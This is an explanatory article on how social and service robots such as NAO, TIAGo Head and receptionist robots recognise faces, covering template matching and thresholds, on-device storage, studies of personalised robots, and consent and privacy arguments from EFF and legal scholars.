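# Face recognition in social and service robots: on-device processing, consent and privacy law

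## How a robot recognises a face and what it stores

Face recognition lets a robot use a camera and software to work out which person on record is standing in front of it. Both social and service robots use it. Social robots, such as front-desk receptionists or companions for people living alone, are built to interact with people through speech, gaze or gesture. Service robots do useful tasks among people, such as delivery, guiding or patrol. Some robots are both, such as a museum guide that chats with the visitors it leads.

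*TIAGo Head* (Cooper, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2025) reviews the small social robots of the past decade. Furhat, which projects an animated face, has been used in banks, museums and shopping centres. NAO is a small humanoid common in classrooms, QTrobot helps in therapy for autistic children, and Lovot and Buddy are wheeled companions for the home. The robot TIAGo Head is a tabletop model from the Barcelona company PAL Robotics, meant for jobs such as reception.

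Face recognition is easy to find in these robots, though not all of them use it. The *ALFaceDetection API* documentation for NAO lists commands to learn a face under a name, forget one person and wipe the whole database, and recognition is on by default. Agibot's *Interactive Secondary Development Guide* includes face recognition among the outputs that outside developers can get from the company's robots. Much of the argument about such robots depends on whose face the software processes, when it does so and what remains afterwards.

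### From camera image to name

*Articulated Humanoid Head for a Robot Receptionist Capable of Natural Human Interaction* (Fonseka, Bandara and colleagues, 2026) describes a receptionist robot from the University of Moratuwa in Sri Lanka and the National University of Singapore. The robot runs face recognition on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer made for robots and similar devices.

The first step is face detection, which finds faces in an image without identifying them. A neural network draws a box around each face and marks five points: the two eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The receptionist's software drops any detection with a confidence below 0.45 and any face more than 135 cm away.

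The software then tracks each face by linking the boxes from one video frame to the next, so that it treats a face that moves slightly as the same face. If someone the robot receptionist has recognised turns away or steps behind another visitor, its software keeps their identity for up to three seconds.

The software then aligns the face by rotating, scaling and shifting the picture until the five points sit in standard positions, and resizes it to 112 by 112 pixels. Without this step, a tilted head could change the result as much as a different person would.

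A second neural network, ArcFace, turns the aligned picture into a list of 512 numbers called a face template, or embedding. No single number stands for a simple feature such as the width of the nose. The network is trained so that two pictures of the same person give lists that lie close together, while pictures of different people give lists that lie far apart. Davis King trained the face recognition network in his open-source library dlib on about 3 million pictures of 7,485 people (*High Quality Face Recognition with Deep Metric Learning*, 2017). The training aimed to map each person's pictures into a ball of radius 0.6 that overlaps nobody else's.

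A robot can recognise people who were not among those 7,485, because the network has learned a general way of placing faces. Enrolment, which means storing a person's template (usually with a name) as a new row in a file, therefore takes no further training. Older robots worked differently. The one in *FaceBots* (Mavridis, Emami and colleagues, 2009) had a separate classifier for every person it knew, so adding someone meant training another classifier.

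The last step compares the new template with the gallery, the set of enrolled templates. The commonest measure is cosine similarity. For a new template $p$ and a stored template $e$, it is

$$\cos(p,e)=\frac{\sum_j p_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}$$

The value is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction, and falls as they diverge. If the software first scales every template to length 1, the denominator disappears and only the sum of products remains. Huang and Xiang (2026), in *Let the Gallery Learn Itself*, a paper on traffic cameras, write out the full decision rule. Let $e_{i,k}$ be the $k$-th stored template of person $i$, since a gallery may hold several per person. The software finds the best score in the whole gallery,

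$$s^*=\max_{i,k}\ \cos(p,e_{i,k})$$

and compares it with a threshold $\tau$. If $s^*\geq\tau$, the answer is the person whose template gave the best score. Otherwise the answer is "unknown".

As a simplified example, suppose each template has only two numbers. The gallery holds Ana at (0.8, 0.6) and Ben at (−0.6, 0.8), and the camera produces (0.6, 0.8). The similarity to Ana is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and to Ben −0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28. With the receptionist's threshold of 0.4, the robot returns "Ana". If Ana's template is deleted from the gallery, the robot returns "unknown" for the same face, because Ben is now the best candidate and 0.28 is below the threshold.

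Some systems instead measure the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between templates, where a small value means a match. For templates of length 1, the two measures are equivalent because the squared distance equals $2-2\cos(p,e)$. Wang and Feng's *DNN-based Face Detection And Recognition* gives thresholds for the OpenCV vision library that fit this formula, with a cosine of 0.363 corresponding to a distance of 1.128. The equivalence does not hold for dlib. When a user reported cosine similarities above 0.9 between different people, King replied that dlib's templates should be compared by Euclidean distance.

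A threshold means little apart from the network it belongs to, and even one network has no single right value. Wang and Feng list a cosine threshold of 0.363 for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test set of photographs, but only 0.212 for a set that pairs frontal views with profiles. If an operator sets the threshold using frontal photographs, the robot will probably miss some enrolled people who walk past side-on. Lowering it to catch them raises the risk of a false match, in which the robot judges two different people to be the same person.

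### What each task in a hotel lobby needs

Person tracking, verification and identification are different tasks, though people often call any use of a camera on faces "face recognition". Person tracking follows the same body or face from frame to frame, whether or not the person has been identified. Verification checks that a person is who they claim to be, which is a one-to-one comparison. Identification searches many enrolled people to find whose face it is, a one-to-many comparison that may find no match. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests one-to-one and one-to-many systems separately, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018).

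A robot in a hotel lobby might do all of these in the course of a morning:

| What the robot does | What it needs | Whose template it computes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turns its head towards whoever is nearest | Face detection | Nobody's |
| Keeps facing one guest while others cross in front | Person tracking | Usually nobody's |
| Hands a parcel to a guest who gives her name | Verification | That guest's |
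| Greets enrolled guests by name as they walk in | Identification | That of everyone whose face it checks |

("Usually", because some trackers also compare numerical descriptions of a person's appearance, to avoid confusing two people who cross paths.)

Much of a robot's polite behaviour, such as looking at people, waiting for them to finish speaking and steering around them, needs only detection and tracking, not a face template. To greet people by name without being told who they are, the robot has to search stored templates.

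A robot cannot tell from the raw picture that a stranger has not enrolled. The rule above needs $p$ before it can return "unknown", so an identifying robot must normally compute a stranger's template and compare it with everyone in the gallery before concluding that nobody fits. When a user asked whether dlib can detect that someone is missing from the database, King replied, "Half its job is to say 'no' when they aren't."

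Researchers call this situation open-set identification. NIST calls a search "mated" if the person has a template in the gallery and "non-mated" if they don't, according to *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026). Unless nearly every guest enrols, most of a lobby robot's searches will be non-mated, and most of the faces it processes will belong to bystanders, people within its sensor range who have not enrolled and may not mean to use it.

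When DEVI, an earlier receptionist robot from Moratuwa, fails to recognise a visitor, it asks for a name and stores the visitor's face only if the visitor agrees (Karunasena, Sandarenu and colleagues, 2021). A visitor who declines still gets answers to their questions. But the robot asks only after its search has failed, so the software has already analysed the visitor's face by the time they can refuse to have it stored.

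Designers can limit whose faces a robot turns into templates. DEVI starts looking for faces only when a ring of proximity sensors detects something within 110 cm, and the 2026 receptionist has its 135 cm limit. A robot could also wait until someone presses a button or shows a card, so that it makes no templates of people who merely walk past. If configured to do so, the software can delete a stranger's template as soon as the comparison fails.

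### PAL Robotics' software as a worked case

PAL Robotics documents its software in unusual detail and has published much of the code, so readers can trace how the whole system processes a face. The software runs on ROS (Robot Operating System), an open-source framework in which separate programs called nodes pass messages to each other. PAL Robotics' *Social perception* states that in version 24.9 of the company's own system, the entire pipeline runs on the robot, without cloud services or the need for an internet connection. It detects people with Google's MediaPipe and identifies faces with dlib. The company warns that both tools sometimes miss or misclassify people.

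The first node, ROS's *hri_face_detect*, finds faces using two detectors. YuNet works better at a distance and marks five points on each face, while MediaPipe Face Mesh works only close up and marks many more. For each face, the node sends out the position, the marked points, a cropped picture and an aligned one, all under a random five-letter label.

PAL's robots follow a standard called ROS4HRI, set out in Open Robotics' *Conventions, Topics, Interfaces for Perception in Human-Robot Interaction*. The standard separates a face ID from a person ID, which are, broadly speaking, for tracking and identification respectively. The face ID is temporary. It loses its meaning once the face leaves the picture, and the detector isn't expected to assign the same one if the person comes back. The person ID is permanent, so that the robot can recognise someone from one encounter to the next, and software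 may save it so that it survives a restart. Someone whom the robot has detected but not yet identified can carry an "anonymous" flag.

According to ROS4HRI's *hri_face_identification*, the identification node takes the aligned picture, computes a dlib template and accepts a match if the distance is 0.5 or less. This is stricter than the 0.6 threshold in dlib's example program, *face_recognition.py*. The result goes to a third node, the person manager, which PAL Robotics' *How to launch the different components for person detection* says combines information on faces, bodies and voices into one record per person.

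The package's default settings affect privacy more than the choice of network does. By default, the node runs identification on every face it receives in every frame, including faces it is already tracking, and it can learn new faces. When a face matches nobody, the node generates a random person ID and adds the template to the database. At shutdown it writes all known faces, including those it has learned, to a file that it loads at the next start.

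With these settings, the software enrols a stranger who walks up to the robot, but without a name. If the same person returns on another day, the robot can link the two visits. How long it can do this depends partly on where the file is stored. The default is the system's temporary directory, which Ubuntu (the version of Linux that TIAGo Head runs) ordinarily empties at a reboot. If an operator picks another location, the file remains until somebody deletes it.

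An operator can also turn learning off. The node then recognises only people already in the database and does not change the database. It still computes a template for every stranger, for the reason given above, but does not keep it.

Deliberate enrolment takes more effort. The operator records each person in several scenes under different lighting, with at least 30 images per scene, and a second program converts the images into a database file. The package's instructions call the file's contents "anonymized face embeddings" because random IDs replace the names. "Pseudonymous" would be more accurate, since the program also prints a list matching each ID to a person, and the embeddings can still be used to pick each person out of a crowd. The photographs stay in a separate folder until someone clears it.

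PAL Robotics' *Social perception with ROS4HRI*, written for the "edge" version that came after 24.9, still lists face detection and recognition among the supported features.

### How much space a gallery takes

Each dlib template has 128 numbers. The code in dlib's *dnn_face_recognition_ex.cpp* stores each one as a 4-byte floating-point value, so a template takes 512 bytes. A gallery of 100 people with one template each needs about 50 kilobytes. PAL's package saves its gallery as text, which makes the file a few times larger. An ArcFace template has 512 numbers and takes 2,048 bytes, so a gallery of 100 people needs about 200 kilobytes.

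Pictures take up far more space than templates. One uncompressed colour frame from a camera like DEVI's, at 1,280 by 1,024 pixels and 3 bytes per pixel, takes up about 3.9 million bytes, as much as 7,680 dlib templates. TIAGo Head's 500-gigabyte drive could in principle hold nearly a billion templates.

The gallery is tiny and the networks are small too (the two that Wang and Feng describe take up about 37 megabytes together), so there is no technical need to send faces to a remote server. Lack of space will also never force an operator to delete anyone, so the robot will keep each person's face data unless somebody decides that it should be deleted.

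Storing more templates per person can improve recognition. Huang and Xiang's system adds a new template to a person's record after a successful recognition if the view differs enough from those already stored, up to 30 in addition to the original. In their tests, storing four such templates instead of one frontal template raised correct identification at a 45-degree angle from 71.2% to 94.5%, although they simulated the angles by altering templates rather than filming people from the side. With dlib's smaller templates, 31 per person would take up only about 16 kilobytes. A guest who agreed to one photograph at the front desk might not expect the robot to keep adding templates to their record.

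### What else a robot may hold

The template is only one of several kinds of data, and often not the most revealing.

- Raw video shows everything in view, including people who never come near the robot, and the room behind them.
- Face crops are small pictures cut from the video, in which a human can recognise the person without any software. DEVI accumulates 10 images of each enrolled person over several visits.
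- Face templates are the lists of numbers described above. People cannot read them, but any program with the same network can compare them, and they are a target for attackers in their own right.
- Names and person IDs connect a template to somebody.
- Interaction logs record what happened. DEVI's database holds the number of times the robot has recognised each person and the date and time of the last occasion.

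Robots can also infer other information from a face or body. The ROS4HRI standard provides for estimated age, gender, facial expression and posture, and TIAGo Head includes a program that labels expressions with terms such as happy, sad and angry. Most of this data passes between programs as live messages and disappears unless something records it, so checking what software a robot runs is not enough to establish what it keeps. Privacy laws differ on which of these kinds of data they cover.

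Interaction logs have grown most with the arrival of language models. The robot in *HARMONI* (2026) encodes a speaker's facial features, retrieves that person's profile, and adds new facts from what the person has just said. *Human-Inspired Context-Selective Multimodal Memory for Social Robots* (2026) describes a system that stores names, home cities, occupations and interests along with memories of past conversations. The system starts storing memories only after a user volunteers a name, and it deletes records on request. In designs like these, the robot uses the face template to look up a profile that contains far more information about the person. The idea predates language models. The 2009 FaceBots robot stored its acquaintances' work history, friend lists and photographs from Facebook alongside its face classifiers.

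Robots differ in where they process and store face data. In on-device processing, the robot does both and sends no face data to a remote server. In a cloud design, the robot sends images or templates to a remote server, which does the recognition and usually stores the gallery. In a mixed design, the robot and the server share the work.

Receptionist robots commonly recognise faces locally but process conversation on an external server, because recognising a face takes much less computing than holding a conversation. The 2026 Moratuwa receptionist identifies faces on its own computer and uses an external server for conversation. DEVI keeps its face database on a local computer but sends visitors' speech to Google's cloud. PAL's robots process faces on board, and TIAGo Head's conversation can run on either a local language model or OpenAI's servers. With a mixed design, a hotel could truthfully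 say that its robot never sends a guest's face anywhere, even though the robot sends everything the guest says to it to an external server.

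## The case for robots that recognise enrolled people

People who want robots to recognise faces usually expect those robots to meet the same people repeatedly. A robot that doesn't recognise someone it has met before has to ask the same questions again and can't refer to earlier conversations. *Multimodal Person Concept Model for Person Identification under Varying Observation Conditions* (2026) argues that service robots need to know whom they are helping to take account of that person's preferences and past interactions. In its demonstration, a Toyota Human Support Robot used a single picture or sound of a person to retrieve what that person had told it earlier.

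Convenience is a large part of the makers' pitch. In *Robots don't just need to see people*, the software vendor Blueskeye promotes recognition as a way to spare known users from logging in, giving a name or wearing a tag. In a home with several users, the robot also has to tell them apart to apply the right person's preferences.

Some people struggle to log in to a robot. Someone with dementia, for example, may forget a password or leave a badge in another room. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) write mostly about risks in *Responsible Personalisation*, but they accept that making users configure a robot themselves disadvantages people who lack technical skill, time or confidence. Once these users are enrolled, face recognition requires no action from them, although someone who can't manage a password may also struggle to give valid consent to enrolment.

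Recognising users can also protect their privacy, because a robot that remembers conversations but can't tell its users apart may repeat one person's secrets to another.

### Early robots that remembered people

The FaceBots project of 2009 was a response to the finding that people spent less and less time with Robovie, an earlier conversational robot, over six months. Mavridis and colleagues thought that relationships with robots would last longer if the person and the robot shared memories and friends. When their robot recognised a face, it asked the person to confirm the name, and offered its second guess if the first was wrong. It then passed on news about mutual friends from Facebook and mentioned when it had last met them.

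The researchers tuned the face recognition on only five people and found that accuracy stopped improving after about 25 frames, or five seconds of video. They planned a long-term field trial to test whether shared memories sustain a relationship, but had not yet run it.

DEVI, the 2021 Sri Lankan receptionist robot, enrolled willing visitors through conversation. Karunasena and colleagues reported that its face recognition was 97.7% accurate on a public set of photographs. The robot responded correctly to 77% of spoken queries in a fairly quiet room and about 50% in a noisy one, so visitors in a busy lobby might do better to type their names on its touch display. The researchers tested the motors, sensors, face recognition and speech, but not whether visitors benefited from being recognised.

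### Does the benefit come from the face or the memory?

Several later experiments compared personalised robots with non-personalised ones. In *Personalization in HRI* (2012), Lee, Forlizzi and colleagues tested a snack delivery robot in a four-month field experiment, with each participant using it for two months. The robot was sociable with everyone, but for half the participants the researchers also tailored the service to their past orders and interactions with the robot. This improved rapport, cooperation and engagement.

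This is good evidence for remembering customers, but not for scanning their faces. *On the impact of robot personalization on human-robot interaction* (2024), a review, lists an ordering website and a laser distance sensor among the service's technology, and snack choices among its data. Customers who order through a website have normally identified themselves before the robot sets off.

The same problem affects *Not Forgotten* (Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues, 2026), a study of Kim, a humanoid robot head with a language model. The researchers asked participants, mostly students, for their names and for preferences such as a comfort food, a hobby and a dream destination, then put the answers into the robot's memory themselves. A week later, each participant watched two videos of the robot responding to the same six prompts, once with the memory and once without. For example, the robot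 with the memory suggested ramen to someone who had named it as their comfort food, whereas without the memory it might suggest ordering pizza.

The 43 people who finished the study rated the robot with memory as more sociable, at 4.40 against 3.77 on a seven-point scale. The gap was a little over half the typical spread in ratings (Cohen's d = 0.60). Ratings of trustworthiness rose most, from 3.21 to 4.09. Overall, 27 people preferred the version with memory and 16 the one without, a split that could be due to chance.

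Memory did not make the robot more disturbing. Ratings for words such as "creepy" and "uncanny" averaged 4.22 without memory and 4.23 with it. But both averages are slightly above the middle of the scale, and the participants had volunteered harmless facts only a week earlier. They might have reacted differently if the robot had unexpectedly mentioned an illness.

*M2HRI* (2026) reports larger effects from a smaller sample of 15 pairs of ratings. Long-term memory raised the naturalness of the interaction by about one point (d = 0.80, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 1.69 points). It raised the robot's perceived awareness of the user's preferences much more (d = 3.27), but a large increase was almost guaranteed, since a robot without memory has few of those preferences to draw on.

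In these experiments the benefit seems to come from what the robot remembers. The robot could find the right record from a face template, but also from a name, a card or a room number. None of the experiments compared two groups given the same remembered content, one identified by face and the other by card, so they do not measure what face recognition adds. Aschenbrenner and colleagues note that any system able to insert personal details into a reply might have worked as well as theirs.

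### The cardiac clinic in Bogotá

The most direct test of a robot that recognises people over months took place at a heart clinic in Colombia. Irfan, Céspedes and colleagues (2022), in *Personalised Socially Assistive Robot for Cardiac Rehabilitation*, followed patients through a planned 18 weeks of twice-weekly treadmill sessions. One group exercised with sensors but no robot. A second group also had a NAO robot that encouraged them, corrected their posture and called staff if their heart rate rose too high. For the third group, the robot also recognised patients, used their names every few minutes, compared each session with the last and commented on missed appointments.

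The study ran for two and a half years, but few patients finished with the recognising robot:

| Group | Recruited | Completed | Stopped for outside reasons | Dropped out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No robot | 15 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Generic robot | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| Recognising robot | 13 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

("Outside reasons" were mainly the Covid-19 pandemic, which halted the last group's sessions in March 2020, along with illness and loss of funding.)

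The robot did not rely on faces alone. A camera on a tablet took the patient's picture, and the robot's software compared the face with those on record and estimated age, gender and height. A statistical model combined these with the time of the session, which was a useful clue because patients had fixed appointments. It then computed a quality score,

$$Q=N\,(P_1-P_2)$$

where $N$ is the number of known patients and $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the probabilities of the two likeliest identities. With five known patients and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, $Q$ is 1.5. If $Q$ exceeded a threshold, the robot greeted the likeliest patient by name. Otherwise it treated the person as new. Multiplying by $N$ makes up for the way probabilities spread more thinly as more people enrol.

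In an earlier four-week trial with 14 people, this method identified people correctly 93.2% of the time. At the clinic, it recognised only 38% of known patients, and face recognition alone recognised 35%, mostly because known patients were misclassified as strangers.

Patients rated the recognising robot as less useful than the generic one, and Irfan and colleagues suspect that recognition failures lowered the rating. Even so, the six who finished gave the personal features a median of 5 out of 5 for enjoyment. They particularly liked the robot using their names, recognising them and tracking their progress. In the videos, patients smiled when the robot recognised them and reacted badly when it misidentified them.

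The medical results don't show a clear advantage for recognition. Recovery heart rate, a measure of how quickly the heart slows after exercise, generally improved more with the generic robot. Patients with the recognising robot needed fewer posture corrections, but this was already true in the first six sessions, so they may have had better posture to begin with. They also trained at higher speeds and steeper inclines, but their group started in October 2019, whereas the other two started in August 2017. By then the staff may have trusted the robot enough to push patients harder.

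The value of the face recognition is even harder to judge because the robot asked patients to confirm their identity on the tablet after every recognition attempt, so that a mistake would not bring up someone else's record. Patients were in effect logging in at each session, so the robot could have used their names and given progress reports without a camera, though it could not have given them the pleasure of being greeted unprompted.

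Much of the benefit did not depend on identifying patients. *A Socially Assistive Robot for Long-Term Cardiac Rehabilitation in the Real World* (Céspedes, Irfan and colleagues, 2021) compared the generic robot with ordinary rehabilitation at the same clinic. Patients with the robot attended more reliably, and their cardiovascular fitness improved faster.

The clinic study also can't support the argument about people who struggle with passwords, because it excluded patients with visual, hearing or cognitive impairments that might stop them using the system. The argument is still plausible and may be the best reason to use a face rather than a card, but it needs a trial that includes people who struggle with passwords.

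Andriella and colleagues also caution that studies of human-robot interaction may suffer from a positivity bias, because researchers look for benefits more often than for harms. They point out that a robot can build a detailed picture of someone only over repeated meetings. The case for recognition is therefore stronger for a robot in a clinic or a home than for one that greets thousands of people once each.

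### Safeguards for enrolled users

Supporters of recognition can point to designs that limit the loss of privacy. The simplest is to enrol only volunteers, as DEVI does, although some dispute how free that choice is.

Voluntary enrolment also keeps the gallery small. A care home's robot may need to recognise 20 residents and a few staff. It would then compare a stranger's face with 20 or 30 others, rather than the many thousands in a police database, so there are fewer chances of a false match. A leak would also affect fewer people.

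Storing data on the robot is another common safeguard, but how well it works depends on the robot's security and what other data it transmits. Kim, for example, keeps its memories in a local database but sends each piece of conversation to OpenAI's servers, which turn it into a searchable list of numbers.

Users can also ask for their data to be deleted. The FaceBots software had commands to remove a person's training pictures and classifier. If a robot also keeps a record about each person, though, deleting the face data only stops it from finding that record automatically. The hobbies, illnesses and family news in the record have to be deleted separately.

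Letting memories fade is not the same as deleting them. Kim's software ranks each memory by

$$R=50\,\mathrm{sim}+S$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how relevant the memory is to the current conversation, from 0 to 1, and $S$ is its strength. A new, emotionally neutral memory starts with a strength of 4.5, which falls to zero after 20 days if the robot never uses it. But relevance can contribute up to 50 points. If the subject comes up again months later, an old memory can still outrank a recent one about something else.

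### Identity as access control

Computer systems routinely use identity to decide who may open which file. A robot could likewise check who is asking before it answers a question. *CONFIDANT* (Tang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2022) describes a household robot that overhears a teenager, Barbara, telling a friend on the phone that she will sneak out to a party. That evening her father asks the robot where she is. He is a legitimate user with a reasonable question, but answering it would betray Barbara's confidence, so knowing that he is her father doesn't settle what the robot should tell him.

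CONFIDANT is a program that decides how strictly to control what a robot may repeat from a conversation. It transcribes the conversation and uses voices to work out how many people took part. It then considers seven features: the speakers' relationship, the emotional tone, the topic, the location, the amount of detail, the number of listeners and any phrases such as "Don't tell anyone this". Rules turn these features into a low, moderate or high level of control. One rule gives high control to a slightly negative conversation between two people with a professional relationship, which might be a difficult talk with a manager.

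Tang and colleagues had 174 people judge the privacy of conversations drawn from 58 written scenarios, some adapted from film scripts. They derived the rules from 46 scenarios and kept 12 for testing. The program chose the right level in about 80% of the 46 scenarios and in 8 of the 12 test scenarios (67%).

In a second study, 95 people watched videos of a robot that answered questions about earlier conversations. They rated its respect for privacy at 3.66 on a scale from 0 to 6 when it used CONFIDANT, and at 1.70 when it told anyone everything. Trust was also higher with CONFIDANT, at 2.87 compared with 1.51, but still just below the middle of the scale. A robot with no discretion is a weak baseline, and the researchers left out conversations about abuse, substance use and severe illness, where a mistake would do the most damage.

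CONFIDANT recognises people by voice, and none of its seven features is the identity of the person who later asks the question. Face recognition could supply that identity. A household robot could then check both who is asking and how private the information is. It might remind Barbara of her doctor's appointment but refuse to mention it to a visitor.

If the robot fails to recognise Barbara, she has to identify herself some other way, which is annoying but safe. Mistaking her sister for her is more serious, because the robot may reveal Barbara's private information. The Bogotá robot mostly made the first kind of error, as its face recognition tended to label known patients as new. Lowering the threshold to fix this would risk mistaking one person for another more often.

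### What personal behaviour reveals to others

The main objection is that a robot can reveal private facts simply by treating people as individuals. Andriella and colleagues, who drew on workshop debates among sixteen experts in fields such as robotics, psychology and law, argue that people nearby may infer someone's health, routines or preferences from how a robot behaves towards them, even without access to the data. A robot can also disclose such things by speaking a reminder aloud in a shared room.

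Patients at the Bogotá clinic attended rehabilitation sessions in groups of perhaps 20, and the robot's script included the line "In the previous session, you experienced difficulty with your heart rate." The robot also remarked on missed sessions. Anyone exercising nearby could have heard these comments, along with the patient's name. The FaceBots robot went further because its purpose was to pass on news. In one demonstration, it told a man that it had seen his friend the evening before and that the friend was doing well.

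Storing templates on the robot does not prevent this, because the disclosure happens through the robot's speech and gestures. Perfect recognition would not prevent it either, because the more reliably a robot recognises its users, the more readily it will say something personal in front of other people.

Designers can reduce the risk that a robot reveals private matters to bystanders. The robot could show a reminder on a small screen, or greet someone by name and leave private matters for later. It could also check who else is listening, but recognising everyone within earshot would require computing face templates for visitors who never enrolled. A more cautious design uses only face detection and lets the robot mention private matters only when it sees one person. The robot would still miss someone listening from the next room, and in a busy clinic it would have few chances to say anything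 personal.

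## The case for asking everyone first, or identifying no one

Voluntary enrolment and small galleries mainly protect people who have chosen to use a robot. They do less for a visitor in the corridor, because a robot that identifies people has to analyse her face before it can tell that she never enrolled. Two stricter views give more weight to people like her. One is that the robot's operator needs her agreement before the robot scans her face, whether or not she enrols. The other is that robots among the public should not identify anyone, even with consent.

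### Asking everyone first

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, made the case for asking everyone first in January 2021. It wants laws that require companies and private individuals to get written opt-in consent before they collect anyone's faceprint (its word for a face template). They could not disclose a faceprint without consent, and could never sell one. They would have to store it securely and delete it once it had served its purpose or after a fixed period, whichever came first. Anyone whose rights they violated could sue. EFF would also bar companies from charging people more, or making them queue longer, for refusing consent.

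EFF wants a complete ban on face recognition by police and other government bodies, but does not want to ban private use. It points out that many people unlock their phones with face recognition, and that a ban on private use would have outlawed the research that exposed the technology's racial bias. Under this scheme, a hotel could run a robot that recognises faces even though a police department could not.

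The hotel would still find the consent rule hard to meet. EFF says that requiring written consent would bar a shop from running face recognition on everyone who walks in. In February 2026, it applied the same reasoning to Meta's plan for smart glasses that recognise faces. To find a match, Meta would have to collect a faceprint from everyone who stepped into view, and it could not possibly get consent from them all. A robot that greets enrolled guests as they cross a lobby would likewise need faceprints, and therefore consent, from everyone it sees.

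A robot could comply by waiting for an enrolled person to press a button and analysing only the face directly in front of it. But recognition would then work much like a login, without most of the unprompted greetings that make it attractive.

### Identifying no one

In *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, Selinger and Hartzog (2019) reject consent as the solution, arguing that nobody can validly agree to face surveillance, partly because the risks to the individual are too opaque to weigh. A guest who enrols today can't know what other software or databases her template might later be used with.

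Selinger and Hartzog also argue that people share an interest in obscurity, which means being able to go about in public without strangers easily working out who they are. If enough people accept face surveillance, those who refuse lose some of that obscurity too. Selinger and Hartzog therefore think individual consent can't justify such surveillance, and they are sceptical of consent even as a basis for verification.

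In *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, Hartzog calls for a ban on the technology and argues that even benign uses make it seem normal. In Northeastern University's *How can we protect our privacy in the era of facial recognition?*, he said he couldn't imagine people being better off with it, "even with permission requirements in place". A robot that welcomes hotel guests by name is one such benign use, and guests who come to like it may object less when a shop or a police force installs similar software.

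The evidence so far for this prediction about public attitudes is mixed. Many people now unlock their phones with their faces, but that familiarity has not made everyone accept other uses. EFF reports that a growing number of communities have banned government use of face recognition.

In a related debate among roboticists, Williams (2022) argues that interactive robots should not recognise or reason about race, and Williams (2023) extends the question to other characteristics such as age and gender. The debate bears on robots that estimate a visitor's age or gender, but it doesn't settle whether robots may recognise individuals, because a robot can match Ana's face to her record without assigning her to a race.

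Bryant and Howard, in *Ethical Considerations of Facial Expression Recognition AI for Human-Robot Interactions*, compare four approaches to reading facial expressions, including not doing it at all. They rate the risks of each:

| Approach | What the robot does | Invasion of privacy | Bias | Data misuse | Mismanaged consent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical non-use | Never analyses expressions | Low | Low | Low | Low |
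| Visible cue perception | Notes a smile without inferring happiness | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Necessary informed consent | Analyses expressions only if the user opts in | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Contextual appropriateness | Follows built-in rules for each setting | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |

These ratings are Bryant and Howard's judgements, not measurements. Non-use scores best throughout, but they don't recommend it for every robot. They think a robot that ignores expressions may seem to lack social skills, which could slow adoption of social robots. They suggest non-use where privacy matters most, and informed consent where the benefits are significant.

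The low ratings for consent don't apply well to identification. A robot can ask the person in front of it before reading their expressions, but it can't ask people first if it identifies them as they arrive. The low ratings for non-use depend on Bryant and Howard's assumption that a robot that doesn't analyse faces collects no data. Such a robot may still record video to find its way around.

### What a robot adds to a camera

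A ceiling camera can run the same software as a robot, so anyone arguing for stricter rules on robots has to show what difference the robot makes. Part of the difference is in the kinds of privacy each can threaten. *Privacy in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rueben and Smart, 2016) surveys definitions of privacy. Informational privacy concerns personal information, and many writers define it as control over what others know. Physical privacy concerns personal space, psychological privacy concerns thoughts and values, and social privacy concerns contact with other people. A ceiling camera mainly threatens informational privacy, but a robot can also follow someone into a room, stand too close or start a conversation.

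Rueben and Smart also summarise the work of the law professor Ryan Calo, who identifies three dangers from robots: surveillance, access to living and working spaces, and social impact. The last includes the loss of solitude and the possibility that robots will be better than humans at extracting information. For *The Privacy Implications of Social Robots* (2019), Lutz, Schöttler and Hoffmann reviewed the literature and interviewed experts. They likewise concluded that robots affect physical, psychological and social privacy, because robots act autonomously and people may bond with them. Lutz, Tamò-Larrieux and Fosch-Villaronga found in *How Social Robots Affect Privacy* that studies still put data protection ahead of these kinds of privacy.

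Coggins (2024) argues in *Rethinking Privacy in the Age of Social Robots* that a robot can intrude on someone's privacy without learning anything about them. Coggins's examples include Kismet, a robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that imitated human facial expressions. Students who shared a workspace with it put up a curtain when they worked late, because its gaze distracted them and eye contact prompted it to start interacting.

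A robot's friendly behaviour may also affect how carefully people think about consent. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that a robot's smiles and hesitations can trigger the instincts people developed for dealing with each other, which makes informed consent harder to obtain. Rueben and Smart cite 35 older studies by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, in which people often responded to pictures and computers as they would to people. In one, a larger image of a face had the same effect as a person coming closer.

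This research shows that people react socially to machines, not that a friendly robot collects more face data than a plain one. A camera can capture a face without the person's cooperation. But friendliness brings people close to the camera and makes them look straight at it. Someone who poses for a selfie with a robot, for example, gives it an excellent frontal view. A distance limit like the Moratuwa receptionist's protects people who walk past, but not those who come over to say hello.

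In *Police Robots Are Not a Selfie Opportunity*, an article for EFF, Guariglia (2021) argues that security robots are deliberately made to seem fun. Knightscope, a US company, makes wheeled security robots that patrol shopping centres and car parks. It boasted in a brochure that its robot in a Los Angeles shopping district had earned over 100,000 social media impressions, and the district held a contest to name the robot. It was unclear whether the robot had stopped any robberies. Knightscope had announced in 2019 that it was developing face recognition, but this does not show that the Los Angeles robot identified anyone.

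Guariglia writes in *Robots in the Age of Digital Surveillance* that a robot can get close to people without arousing the suspicion that a police officer might.

Knightscope replies that its robots don't expose people to any surveillance they haven't already experienced, and that people have no expectation of privacy in public. This reasonably answers complaints about video alone, since many shopping centres already have security cameras. It is less convincing for face recognition, because most shoppers expect to be filmed but not identified by name. The company's point about expectations also refers to the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts searches by the government and so doesn't settle what a private shop ought to do.

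### Leaked faces and later software

People cannot replace their faces as they can a stolen password. EFF cites the theft of about 184,000 travellers' face images from a contractor to US Customs and Border Protection. If a robot's gallery leaks, the operator can switch to a different neural network so that the stolen templates no longer work with the robot. But this does little for the people in the gallery, because a thief who has the old network can run it on new photographs of them and compare the results with the stolen templates.

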